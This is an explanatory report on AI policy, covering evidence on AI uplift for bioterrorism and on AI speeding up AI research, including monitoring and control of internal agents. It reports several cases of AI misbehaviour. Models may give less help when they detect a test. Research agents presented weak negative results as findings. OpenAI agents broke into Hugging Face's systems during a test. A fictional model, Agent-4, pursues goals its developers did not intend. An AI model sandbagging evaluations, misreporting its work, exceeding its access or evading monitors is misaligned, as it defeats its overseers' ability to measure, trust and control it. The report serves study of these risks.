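Analysts could check the ransomware estimate against the ransoms criminals had collected, but the modern record contains almost no sophisticated biological attacks to check an estimate against. The evidence consists of tests of single steps and experts' forecasts, and most of the tests cover steps where a chatbot can easily help. An intervention helps most when it acts on a step that holds attackers back.

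In general terms, the chain has seven steps:

1. Intent: a person or group decides to cause mass harm with a disease.
2. Knowledge: they learn enough to make a workable plan.
3. Materials: they obtain what the plan requires.
4. Laboratory work: they produce a working agent.
5. Release: they use it before anyone stops them.
6. Spread: the disease passes from person to person.
7. Response: detection, treatment and vaccines come too late to prevent mass deaths.

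*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) sorts the middle steps of a similar chain by what makes each one hard. Planning mostly takes information, which chatbots supply. Acquiring materials and releasing the weapon involve physical obstacles. Laboratory work depends on *tacit knowledge*, skill that people learn through practice and find hard to put into words.

As in the ransomware chain, a step that often succeeds already has little room to improve. If half of a group's plans would be sound without help, a perfect planning assistant could at most double its chance of success. Help with laboratory work could raise that chance far more if nearly every attempt now fails at that stage.

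### From a test result to a yearly risk

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates the risk of a lone attacker or very small group engineering a virus and causing an epidemic. The estimate has six parts: how many people of each type there are, what share could make a virus in a laboratory, what share would still be caught or stopped, what share would try in a given year, how often an attack would grow into an epidemic, and how many people an epidemic would kill.

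Righetti then supposes that future AI systems pass two tests. In the first, a randomised trial finds that AI enables an extra 10 per cent of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a virus as complex as influenza. In the second, an expert panel judges attack plans written with AI to be satisfactory. The table gives the estimates with their 90 per cent ranges.

| Estimate | Baseline | AI passes both tests |
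|---|---|---|
| People able to engineer a virus | 89,000 (23,000–405,000) | 981,000 (206,000–4.9 million) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |

The number of capable people rises elevenfold but the risk only about sevenfold, because most of the newly capable belong to groups that Righetti thinks are less likely to try. Righetti estimates that about 0.3 per million doctoral-level laboratory biologists try each year, compared with 0.06 per million science graduates. The rate for graduates is double their baseline, so the estimate assumes that AI affects intent as well as ability, an assumption that a laboratory trial can't test. Without the doubling, the risk with AI would be more than a third lower.

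Six specialists and five *superforecasters*, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, reviewed the work and gave their own estimates, with medians of 0.1 per cent without AI and 0.6 per cent with it. The ranges are wide and overlap, but the experts can be unsure of both levels and still be fairly confident of an increase, because someone who thinks the baseline is high will usually think the figure with AI is high too.

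### What a knowledge test can show

The best-known indicator for this threat is the *Virology Capabilities Test* (VCT), which measures the ability to solve practical problems in virology experiments. Expert virologists score about 22 per cent. According to figures collected by Anterola and colleagues, GPT-4o scored about 30 per cent in August 2024, Claude Opus 4 about 35 per cent in May 2025 and GPT-5.5 about 52 per cent in April 2026.

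*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, connects this indicator to risk. It asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, first without conditions and then supposing that AI had reached various levels of ability by early 2026. The specialists' median was 0.3 per cent without conditions and 1.5 per cent if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT.

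That result had already happened, though most participants didn't expect it until after 2030. When the institute and SecureBio, the biosecurity group behind the test, compared OpenAI's o3 with the teams in April 2025, o3 matched the best of them.

Taken at face value, this implies a fivefold rise in risk. But *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that the institute later put a similar question to 77 forecasters, and their median was again 0.3 per cent. The comparison is loose because the second panel consisted of different people. Their question was also slightly broader, since it included outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage, which should, if anything, have raised the median.

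One explanation is that the first question measured more than the effect of the test result. A forecaster who imagines AI beating virologists five years early will also imagine faster progress at everything else. The 1.5 per cent is a forecast for a world in which that result occurs, and is weak evidence of how much risk the ability itself adds. A policy that assumed a fivefold rise in risk once AI reached that result on the VCT would have been triggered in spring 2025, but later forecasters would not have agreed that risk had risen that much.

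### The laboratory trial

The most direct evidence on the laboratory step comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet but not AI tools. The other could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' filters against dangerous requests.

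Participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their tasks stood in for the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Participants got safety training and a stocked laboratory but no instructions, and had to pick the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. The assessors didn't know which group a sample came from.

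Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). This is a *null result*, meaning that the difference was not statistically significant. When planning the trial, Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

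Other results favoured AI. On the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without, just short of the usual standard for significance. The researchers also split the work into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Using a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42. The 95 per cent range was 0.74 to 2.62, or from about a quarter fewer successes to more than twice as many. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the main result, so it deserves less weight than the one they had registered in advance.

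The trial is more informative about Righetti's test, which uses percentage points instead of ratios. A standard 95 per cent interval for the difference between the groups, calculated from the counts of successes, runs from about 10 points worse with AI to about 7 points better, which excludes a 10-point gain. The AI models of mid-2025 therefore probably did not meet the laboratory half of the test. The comparison is imperfect because the trial's tasks were separate and simplified and not all the participants were science students, but a simplified version of the test should have been easier to pass than the full one. Righetti is also one of the trial's senior authors.

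### Why high scores did not carry over

Experts write the questions in tests like the VCT, using the correct technical terms. Hong and colleagues point out that a novice may not know what to ask or recognise a wrong answer. During the trial, models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and supplies. People with AI first requested materials sooner than those without it, but were no more likely to request the right ones.

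Some of the knowledge is also hard to convey in text. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a hand movement or the look of healthy cells is easier to learn from a video. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it helped them less than they had believed, while people without it increasingly thought it would have helped.

The participants may also have been poor at using the models. Two fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. But participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have changed the result.

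Parry and colleagues asked their 77 forecasters to predict the outcome before it was known, and the median prediction was 12 per cent success without AI and 27 per cent with it. Virologists were furthest off, at 30 and 40 per cent. Experts greatly overestimated how much AI would help a beginner at the bench, although the VCT forecasts had greatly underestimated how quickly it would do well on a written test. It is therefore hard to trust estimates that infer AI's help at the bench directly from its test results, as many informal arguments about this threat do.

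After learning the result, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered again lowered their estimate of epidemic risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Their median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. They said they would put the risk at 0.7 per cent if a later trial found success rates of 25 per cent with AI and 5 per cent without. A fivefold rise in laboratory success would roughly double the risk, because an attacker still has to pass the other steps.

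### What the trial leaves open about newer models

By early October 2026, no research group appeared to have published a comparable laboratory trial with that year's models. The leading models' VCT score had risen by about 10 points since the earlier trial ended. The test predicted laboratory success poorly in that trial, so the higher score may reflect little additional help in the laboratory, but a trial of older models can't rule out that newer ones help more.

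The bottleneck may also move. Anterola and colleagues list systems that combine AI with smart glasses and robots to assist with laboratory work in real time, which would address the weakness that made YouTube more useful than a chatbot. They conclude that the physical and hands-on barriers still hold but are eroding, and that policymakers should treat them as temporary. None of the systems they cite has carried out an attack from start to finish.

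Hong and colleagues warn against reading their result as a worst case. The trial tested only novices, so it doesn't show whether AI helps trained biologists, who can phrase questions properly and catch errors. The forecasters expected the success rate with AI to be 7 per cent if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 11 per cent if it were repeated in 2030. A result far above those figures would be a clear sign that the hands-on barrier had weakened.

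### Sceptics and precautionary thresholds

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the evidence when GPT-4 and Claude 3 were current. Of the four studies it found on chatbots and attack planning, the one with the most alarming conclusion had no comparison group using only the internet. Two studies with such a group, which had 45 and 100 participants, found no significant difference. The fourth, by Anthropic, reported "minor uplift" without saying whether it was significant. Peppin and colleagues concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk, and that access to information was only an early part of the chain leading to an attack. They called for studies of the whole chain and more attention to AI tools built specifically for biology.

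The review's assessment of the models is out of date, though it did not claim that later models would be harmless. Its point about the chain has held up well, since Hong and colleagues found the bottleneck roughly where the review said to look.

AI companies now act before they have proof of harm. Anthropic has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. *CB-1* covers a model that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. *CB-2* covers a model that could significantly help more capable groups, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. In May 2025, Anthropic provisionally declared that its model Claude Opus 4 had crossed CB-1, as a precaution, because it could not rule out the danger.

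Anthropic's findings in 2026 have followed the same pattern. Anterola and colleagues record that in April it kept the CB-1 safeguards for Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview and judged that neither had crossed CB-2. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic reached the same conclusion on CB-2 for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could considerably help well-resourced attackers, but Anthropic still judged that CB-2 had not been crossed.

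The wording leaves a lot of room for judgement. Anthropic has conceded that it is hard to be sure whether a model passes CB-1, and that many models already give "significant help" if CB-2 is read literally. It plans to revise the text. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as "High" in biology while saying it lacked definitive evidence, and Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the company's equivalent level.

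Anthropic's own trials show how weak the evidence behind such decisions is. People using Claude Opus 4 wrote plans that scored 1.82 times as high as those of a comparison group. With Opus 4.5 the figure was 1.97, just under the warning level of 2.0 that the company had set in advance. Anthropic later judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and the company published no margins of error, so both the rise and the dip could be due to chance. The scores may also be too low if a model gives less help when it detects a test.

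The sceptics and the companies disagree less about these facts than about what has to be proved. Peppin and colleagues argue that policy should wait for sound evidence that AI adds risk. A company that adopts safeguards because it can't rule out the danger is asking for evidence of safety instead. Which approach is right depends mainly on how much harm a mistake would do. Filters deny legitimate researchers some useful answers, but a company can loosen them later, whereas an epidemic is irreversible. This favours precaution when safeguards impose little burden and a company can remove them. The case is weaker for measures that are burdensome or hard to undo, and a government has more reason to wait for laboratory evidence before adopting those.

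Anterola and colleagues tried to replace the companies' separate wordings with one minimum standard, but couldn't yet set one for biology. They wanted an indicator that covered the whole chain, that several organisations accepted, and on which AI models had not already reached the top score. None met all three conditions, so they could only describe what the standard would look like. Specialists would estimate the uplift at each step, and a simulation would combine the estimates. Safeguards would be required if, for instance, the chance of success at least doubled in one simulation in ten, with the gains coming from the materials, laboratory or release steps. A high VCT score would be necessary but not sufficient.

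Even then, nobody could check the estimates against a record of attacks. The proposed standard is also meant for mass-casualty events, while California's AI safety law, SB 53, counts a single incident with more than 50 deaths as catastrophic, so a company could stay within the standard and still face a risk that the law covers.

### What each intervention needs in order to work

*Refusals and filters* act mainly on the knowledge step, and on laboratory work to the extent that a chatbot can coach someone through it. As with ransomware, they work only if attackers can't get equal help from a model without safeguards. The obvious source of such help is an *open-weight* model, whose developer publishes its parameters so that anyone can run and alter it, including by removing its safeguards.

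In late September 2026, the best closed model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of general benchmarks, was Claude Opus 5.5, with a score of 58, according to Artificial Analysis's page on the model. Xiaomi claimed a score of 46.3 for its open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro, ahead of its open rivals, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026). The best open models clearly trail the best closed ones. But to defeat the CB-1 safeguards, an open model only has to match Claude Opus 4, for which Anthropic first thought them necessary in May 2025, rather than Opus 5.5. The safeguards still keep that level of help out of reach in October 2026 only if open models trail by more than 16 months in the relevant biology.

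The general index can't show whether the lag is long enough, because it does not test virology and its points do not convert into months. Its results still make that a risky assumption. The assumption is safer for CB-2, which concerns abilities that the strongest closed models may only now be approaching. A better indicator would be the VCT score of the best open-weight model, compared with Claude Opus 4's 35 per cent and updated with each major release.

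Closed models also differ in what they refuse. Marshall and colleagues wrote 542 test questions, of which a model should refuse 398 from the general public and answer 144. Some models freely give high-risk information, while others refuse harmless science questions. An attacker can put each question to whichever model will answer it, so the protection is only as good as that of the most permissive capable model. A high refusal rate at one company is therefore weak evidence about the risk to the public. The test's middle category, dual-use research that verified scientists could see and others could not, is meant to hinder legitimate work less.

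*Limits on open release* are meant to keep the assumption behind refusals true, which assumption-based planning calls a shaping action. They work only if every developer near the frontier accepts them, including those in other countries. An American or European limit would not stop Xiaomi, a Chinese company, from publishing a model at home. The limits also have to be in place before models gain the dangerous ability, because nobody can recall a model that people have already copied. This makes them among the hardest measures to justify on a null result, and among the hardest to apply in time if the next result is different.

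*Screening of DNA orders* restricts access to materials. Companies that make DNA check who the customer is and whether the sequence is dangerous. Screening works the same way whichever AI model the attacker used, and it acts at a physical barrier, where Anterola and colleagues think protection matters most. But it depends on all suppliers taking part and on attackers having no other way to get what they need. Anterola and colleagues treat materials as a step with several routes, so blocked attackers may switch to another, as in the insurer's case. Screening is worth more if the other routes are much harder, and specialists disagree about whether they are.

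Refusals and screening also support each other. Righetti's concerns include AI helping people get round defences such as screening, and Marshall and colleagues place questions about this in their highest-risk category. An analyst who treated the two safeguards as independent would overstate how much protection screening provides when refusals fail.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its specialists about model safeguards and DNA screening together. Their median estimate of the risk was 1.25 per cent a year if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell to 0.4 per cent if frontier models had to be closed and protected against attempts to bypass their safeguards, and if major economies required DNA companies to screen customers and orders. The package would therefore remove about nine tenths of the risk that AI had added to the 0.3 per cent baseline. This is the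 strongest published support for these interventions, but the forecast covers all of them at once, so it doesn't show how much risk would remain if screening became law while capable open models stayed available.

*Faster detection and vaccines* act on the last two steps, after the other barriers have failed. They work without anyone knowing the attacker's identity, intentions or choice of AI model, and they also help against natural epidemics. On Righetti's figures, safeguards that removed every effect of AI would cut expected deaths from 14,000 a year to the baseline of 2,000, while halving the deaths in each epidemic would cut them to 7,000. But if AI added nothing to the risk, the safeguards would save nobody, and halving the deaths in each epidemic would still save 1,000 lives a year.

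Response works only if health authorities notice the outbreak early and get a vaccine made, distributed and accepted before the disease has done most of its damage. An agent that existing vaccines did not protect against, the kind CB-2 covers, would make this much harder. Response therefore looks most dependable against the known diseases that CB-1 covers, where the assumption behind refusals is weakest.

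| Step | Assumption | Intervention | Indicator | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | No unguarded model gives equal help | Refusals and filters | Best closed and best open-weight model on a general index | 58 and 46.3 (September 2026) |
| Knowledge and laboratory work | Developers in all countries accept the limits before a dangerous model is out | Limits on open release | Best VCT score, against 22% for experts | About 52% (April 2026) |
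| Materials | All suppliers screen, and other routes are much harder | Screening of DNA orders | Forecast yearly epidemic risk, without and with screening and model safeguards | 1.25% and 0.4% (2025) |
| Laboratory work | The danger cannot be ruled out, and safeguards arrive before novices can do the work | Safeguards tied to CB-1 | Novices who complete the core tasks, with and without AI | 5.2% and 6.6% (models of mid-2025) |
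| Spread and response | Detection and vaccines outpace the disease | Faster detection and vaccine production | Time from first case to detection, and to a vaccine in use | No modern attack to measure |

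## AI that speeds up AI research: testing policies against the AI 2027 scenario

The ransomware and biological chains each begin with somebody who intends harm. An AI company can start this one just by trying to build a better product. The best-known version is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, through five steps:

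1. AI models automate coding, so researchers can test ideas faster.
2. AI models automate research itself, including the choice of what to test.
3. Progress speeds up, because each generation of models helps to build a better one.
4. Developers race. Each company fears falling behind, so neither slows down to check its models.
5. Oversight falls behind, because people can no longer follow the work their AI models do.

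The final danger in the scenario is that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, which is a separate threat model. The speed of AI progress matters to policy in its own right because it determines how long companies and governments have to notice a problem and respond.

### Writing the story in which a policy works

A list of steps and interventions can make a policy look better than it is, because nobody has to say what each company or government would do next. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) suggests that anyone who recommends a policy should write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. At each point, the writer asks what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor is doing what best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. If a government in the story passes up an obvious advantage,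 the writer has to explain why.

The group treats this as a minimum standard. A writer who can't produce a good story has probably found a serious problem with the policy, but producing one doesn't prove that the policy is good overall.

Liability law, one policy to test against the scenario, would make AI developers pay for harm their models cause. In *AI 2027*, a model called Agent-4 speeds up OpenBrain's research fiftyfold, but the company doesn't know whether Agent-4 shares its goals. OpenBrain may lose control of Agent-4 if it keeps using it, but shutting it down would give up the company's two-month lead over DeepCent.

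The prospect of a lawsuit hardly affects that choice. Liability deters a company by making it count future damages as a cost, which requires a court to award them and a company able to pay. After a loss of control on the scale the story describes, there might be neither, whereas losing to DeepCent would hurt OpenBrain within months. Liability might have prevented some risky public releases earlier, but OpenBrain uses Agent-4 only internally.

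Supporters of liability can reply that it is meant for a different scenario. If the main danger is misuse, courts would still function after the harm and could make a developer pay. A company that expected to pay for a share of ransomware losses would have a reason to strengthen its safeguards. The AI Futures Project accepts this reply, because the two sides can then debate their central disagreement, which is how likely each scenario is, instead of liability in general. The group criticizes people who expect a race with unsafe AI and still recommend liability. For a measure that is only one part of a package, it suggests finding a scenario in which the measure makes a difference, then asking how likely that scenario is.

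The group also found a gap in its own plans this way. In a later scenario about how the US government should act, the group wanted the United States and China to pause development before either had an AI model that could outperform human programmers. But both countries would look for ways to break the agreement, and much of the technology for catching them didn't exist yet. The group therefore added a crash programme for verification earlier in the story and changed its current policy priorities to match.

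At the speeds in *AI 2027*, a country that cheated with a model like Agent-4 would do almost a year of ordinary research in a week, so inspectors would have to catch it within days. A list of policies that included both a pause and a verification programme could still fail if the programme started too late, and putting dates on events makes that kind of mistake easier to see.

The group names four costs of the method:

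- Readers can get stuck on details, because a story doesn't show which details are load-bearing or how confident the writer is in each.
- A story takes longer to read than a list of principles, which matters to a busy policymaker.
- Writing something concrete can make people more confident even if they have glossed over the parts they don't understand.
- Planners may anchor on one story, although even their best guess about the future may be unlikely. The group considers this perhaps the biggest risk, and recommends writing several scenarios and choosing policies that work in many of them.

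One weakness of the equilibrium question, which a reader raised in a comment on the essay, is that ego or whim sometimes drives governments more than national interest does. The essay allows for such behaviour if the writer gives a reason for it, but it is hard to write a convincing story about a whim.

Scenario scrutiny shows whether a policy fits a story. It can't show whether the world is following that story, which takes measurements.

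### How long a task AI can finish

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures their *time horizon*. It gives models software tasks and estimates how long each task would take a skilled person. It then fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to this length. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the model has a one in two chance of success. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put it at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, and estimated that time horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. A later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to a fifth.

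Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that METR found Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, which was at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

A model's time horizon is the task length at which its success rate falls to one half. Estimating it depends on the model's failures, and the strongest models fail too few tasks for a precise estimate. Suppose the ten longest tasks each take people eight hours, and a model's odds of success multiply by 1.8 whenever its horizon doubles. A model with a 20-hour horizon would solve about seven of the ten, and a model with a 60-hour horizon would solve eight or nine. One or two lucky results could therefore triple the estimate.

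The time horizon measures the coding step but little of the research step, and it doesn't directly measure the pace of progress. A model might finish in an hour what takes a programmer two days, but research would go little faster if the team then had to wait a week for available computers to run the experiment. Anthropic concedes that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this takes evidence from inside the companies.

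### How much of the work AI does

In September 2026, Anthropic released some of that evidence in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The paper covers how much of Anthropic's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates computing power.

For the first, Anthropic created an R&D Automation Index, based on a scale by the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026), AI at AL3 can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leading", it can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1 per cent of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. By then, more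 than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, but none was at AL5.

Anthropic derived these figures from internal records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to rate the work. It acknowledges weaknesses that include the lack of a standard method and the risk of having AI systems judge AI's work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026). A rater that consistently overrated AI's contribution would have inflated both the February and August figures. The rise is therefore harder to dismiss than the level, unless the records themselves changed, for instance because agents document their work more thoroughly than people do. People could check the models' ratings by rating a sample of the same records. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, mentions the idea of other companies reproducing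 the index and having third parties validate it.

Even a perfectly rated index would measure the share of work AI does, not the speed of research. If Claude did its 26 per cent instantly and nothing else changed, the other 74 per cent would take as long as before, so research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. This is *Amdahl's law*, which says that the parts of a process that don't speed up limit the overall gain. Doubling the speed of research would require AI to do half the work instantly, and Agent-4's factor of 50 would require 98 per cent. The gain at Anthropic could be above 1.35, because Claude also helps with most of the work it doesn't lead, or below it, because the work it leads still takes time. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports that human code review has already become the constraint there.

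OpenAI has released a different indicator, its researchers' spending on coding agents. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, reproduces an OpenAI chart on which the median researcher's daily spending rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. Willison guesses that the steepest part of the rise began when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Spending is an input to research, so it shows that researchers find agents worth paying for, but not how much faster researchers make discoveries.

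Anthropic's monitoring figures are relevant to the last step, oversight. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checks every action before it happens, and in August it blocked roughly 21,000 decisions out of a billion, or one in 47,000. Another system reviews the agents' transcripts afterwards. It flags about 100,000 a week, and about 50 of those reach a person. Business Today reports that one or two transcripts per thousand are flagged, so people see about one in every one to two million.

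That may be enough if the monitors pick the right 50. But the number of blocked actions can't show whether they do, since nobody knows how many harmful actions the monitors missed. A better indicator would be how many deliberately planted violations the monitors catch. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues for tracking automation's effects on oversight as well as automation itself, because benchmarks don't show whether oversight is keeping up.

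### Whether progress has doubled in pace

Tracking the step in which progress speeds up requires measuring the pace itself. In the system cards it publishes with new models, Anthropic tests for a sustained twofold acceleration in progress that is attributable to AI.

Each part of that test guards against a different false alarm. Requiring the acceleration to be sustained rules out a temporary jump. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026), warned that a recent jump in results was a single data point, possibly due to an unusually large increase in training compute that the company could not sustain. Requiring the acceleration to be attributable to AI excludes a doubling that comes from hiring more researchers or buying more chips.

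Attributing progress to AI is the hard part, because a company can't rerun the same year without AI. It could give a stronger model to randomly chosen teams and compare their progress with that of other teams, but results from a few teams may not apply to a whole company whose teams share the same computers.

The test is also a late indicator. If a doubling has to last six months to count as sustained, the company will have made as much progress as it used to make in a year before anyone can confirm the doubling. Todd concluded in May 2026 that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration.

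### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, look further ahead and ask when progress would keep speeding up even if a company added no more researchers or computing power, which they call a *self-sustaining acceleration*. Fully automating research does not guarantee this, because the difficulty of finding good ideas may grow faster than AI's ability to find them.

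Their condition multiplies three *elasticities*, each of which is the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1 per cent change in another:

return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI capability > 1

If the product is above one, each improvement leads to a proportionally larger one. If it is below one, each leads to a smaller one, and the acceleration fades.

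The paper estimates the return to research by comparing two growth rates. The efficiency of algorithms has roughly tripled each year, so reaching a given level of capability takes a third of the computing power it took a year earlier. Research effort has also roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. The paper measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines dozens of benchmarks into one score, and estimates the effect of algorithms on capability at about 6.5. The product exceeds one if an extra ECI point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made its research at least 15 per cent more productive.

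Nobody has measured that effect properly. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it roughly from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that AI made them four times as productive. Models had gained 16 ECI points since early 2025, when the benefit of AI was not clearly above zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, which is below the threshold. The true figure is probably lower. The researchers think the engineers very likely overestimated their gain, and research also takes computing power, which doesn't become more productive when engineers do. But the researchers also think the gain per point is rising.

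The comparison depends heavily on the other numbers. The authors cite one estimate that the efficiency of algorithms is growing tenfold a year instead of threefold. Using it in the formula raises the return to research to 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, below their 9 per cent estimate of the actual gain. Research effort may also be growing faster than they assumed, which would raise the threshold again. For example, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding assistance had grown a hundredfold in six months. The formula is therefore more useful for showing which data companies should publish than for deciding whether the condition holds.

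Feedback too weak to sustain itself could still speed up progress a great deal. With a gain of 9 per cent a point, the product is a little under 0.6. If it stayed there while the other inputs kept growing as before, each unit of extra speed would add nearly 0.6 of a unit, which would add 0.6 as much again, and so on. The total would be 1/(1 − 0.6), or about 2.5 times the speed without feedback. Anthropic's test for a doubling could then come out positive even if the condition for self-sustaining acceleration had never been met. If AI made engineers only twice as productive, the same calculation would give a factor of about 1.4.

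Several things could weaken the feedback loop over time. Experiments may need more computing power than AI can save. A program that already runs at half its maximum efficiency can become at most twice as efficient. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that picks only the apples within its reach, so early gains may be a poor guide to later ones. Progress could speed up only on work that is easy to check, such as coding and mathematics. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI can become good at solving problems in general only through slow, expensive contact with the real world.

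Two researchers who co-wrote the economics paper say in a note for METR (2026) that the evidence for these limits is not overwhelming, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### What research agents can do so far

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the best direct test of the research step. The researchers took the central questions from two unpublished papers and gave each to an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 in credits for using AI models, and extra computing power for experiments. The agents couldn't look up the answers because the papers weren't online. The people who wrote the two papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

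The agents did all the engineering without human help, but both papers were clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed sensible directions, then tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. Both abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their credits unspent. They asked other AI systems to review their drafts dozens of times, never got an acceptance, and responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. A further run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had much the same result.

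Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written what they read and may have preferred their own approach. The agents also predate GPT-6 Astra. Still, the result is consistent with the rise in Anthropic's index. If much of a company's research and development is engineering, agents could lead a quarter of it and still be unable to decide what is worth investigating. This would place the AI of mid-2026 between the coding and research steps.

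Ramez Naam's objection in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026) supports the same conclusion. He reads the results on OpenAI's real research tasks as flat. If he is right, heavier use of agents has not yet made models better at such tasks. Flat results are weaker evidence about the pace of progress, because a test of what models can do alone doesn't measure how much faster people work with them.

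In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that measurable quantities had progressed at about 65 per cent of the pace in its own scenario. At that rate, an event that the scenario places two years after publication would take about three. But most of the graded period comes before the point in the scenario when AI does much of the research, so the estimate is better evidence of the pace of progress before the feedback begins than of how strong the feedback will be. It is a reason to push back the scenario's dates, but it gives little reason to dismiss the later steps.

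### What the proposals of 2026 assume

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress at the frontier of AI in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. According to a summary on PyTorchKR (2026), a Korean developers' forum, he called for this because AI had started to help build its successors across the industry, and because a group of OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking ability. Separately, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI development.

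*Embedded evaluators* are the part that a company can adopt alone. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as the automation index. After a workshop with experts, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reported in *When AI Builds AI* that nearly all the evidence on automated AI research comes from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Embedded evaluators would address this problem.

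The plan assumes that evaluators can see the relevant evidence and tell others what it shows. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) offers some support for this assumption. It drew on non-public material and publicly concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low.

A newer case, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is less encouraging. METR had high-level access and could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes it more important for others to examine it. Anthropic's reason was that the information could accelerate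 other developers. This is a serious concern in a race, because a public account of how AI speeds up research would also help rivals. Giving the full evidence to a government body, but not to the public, would avoid some of this conflict.

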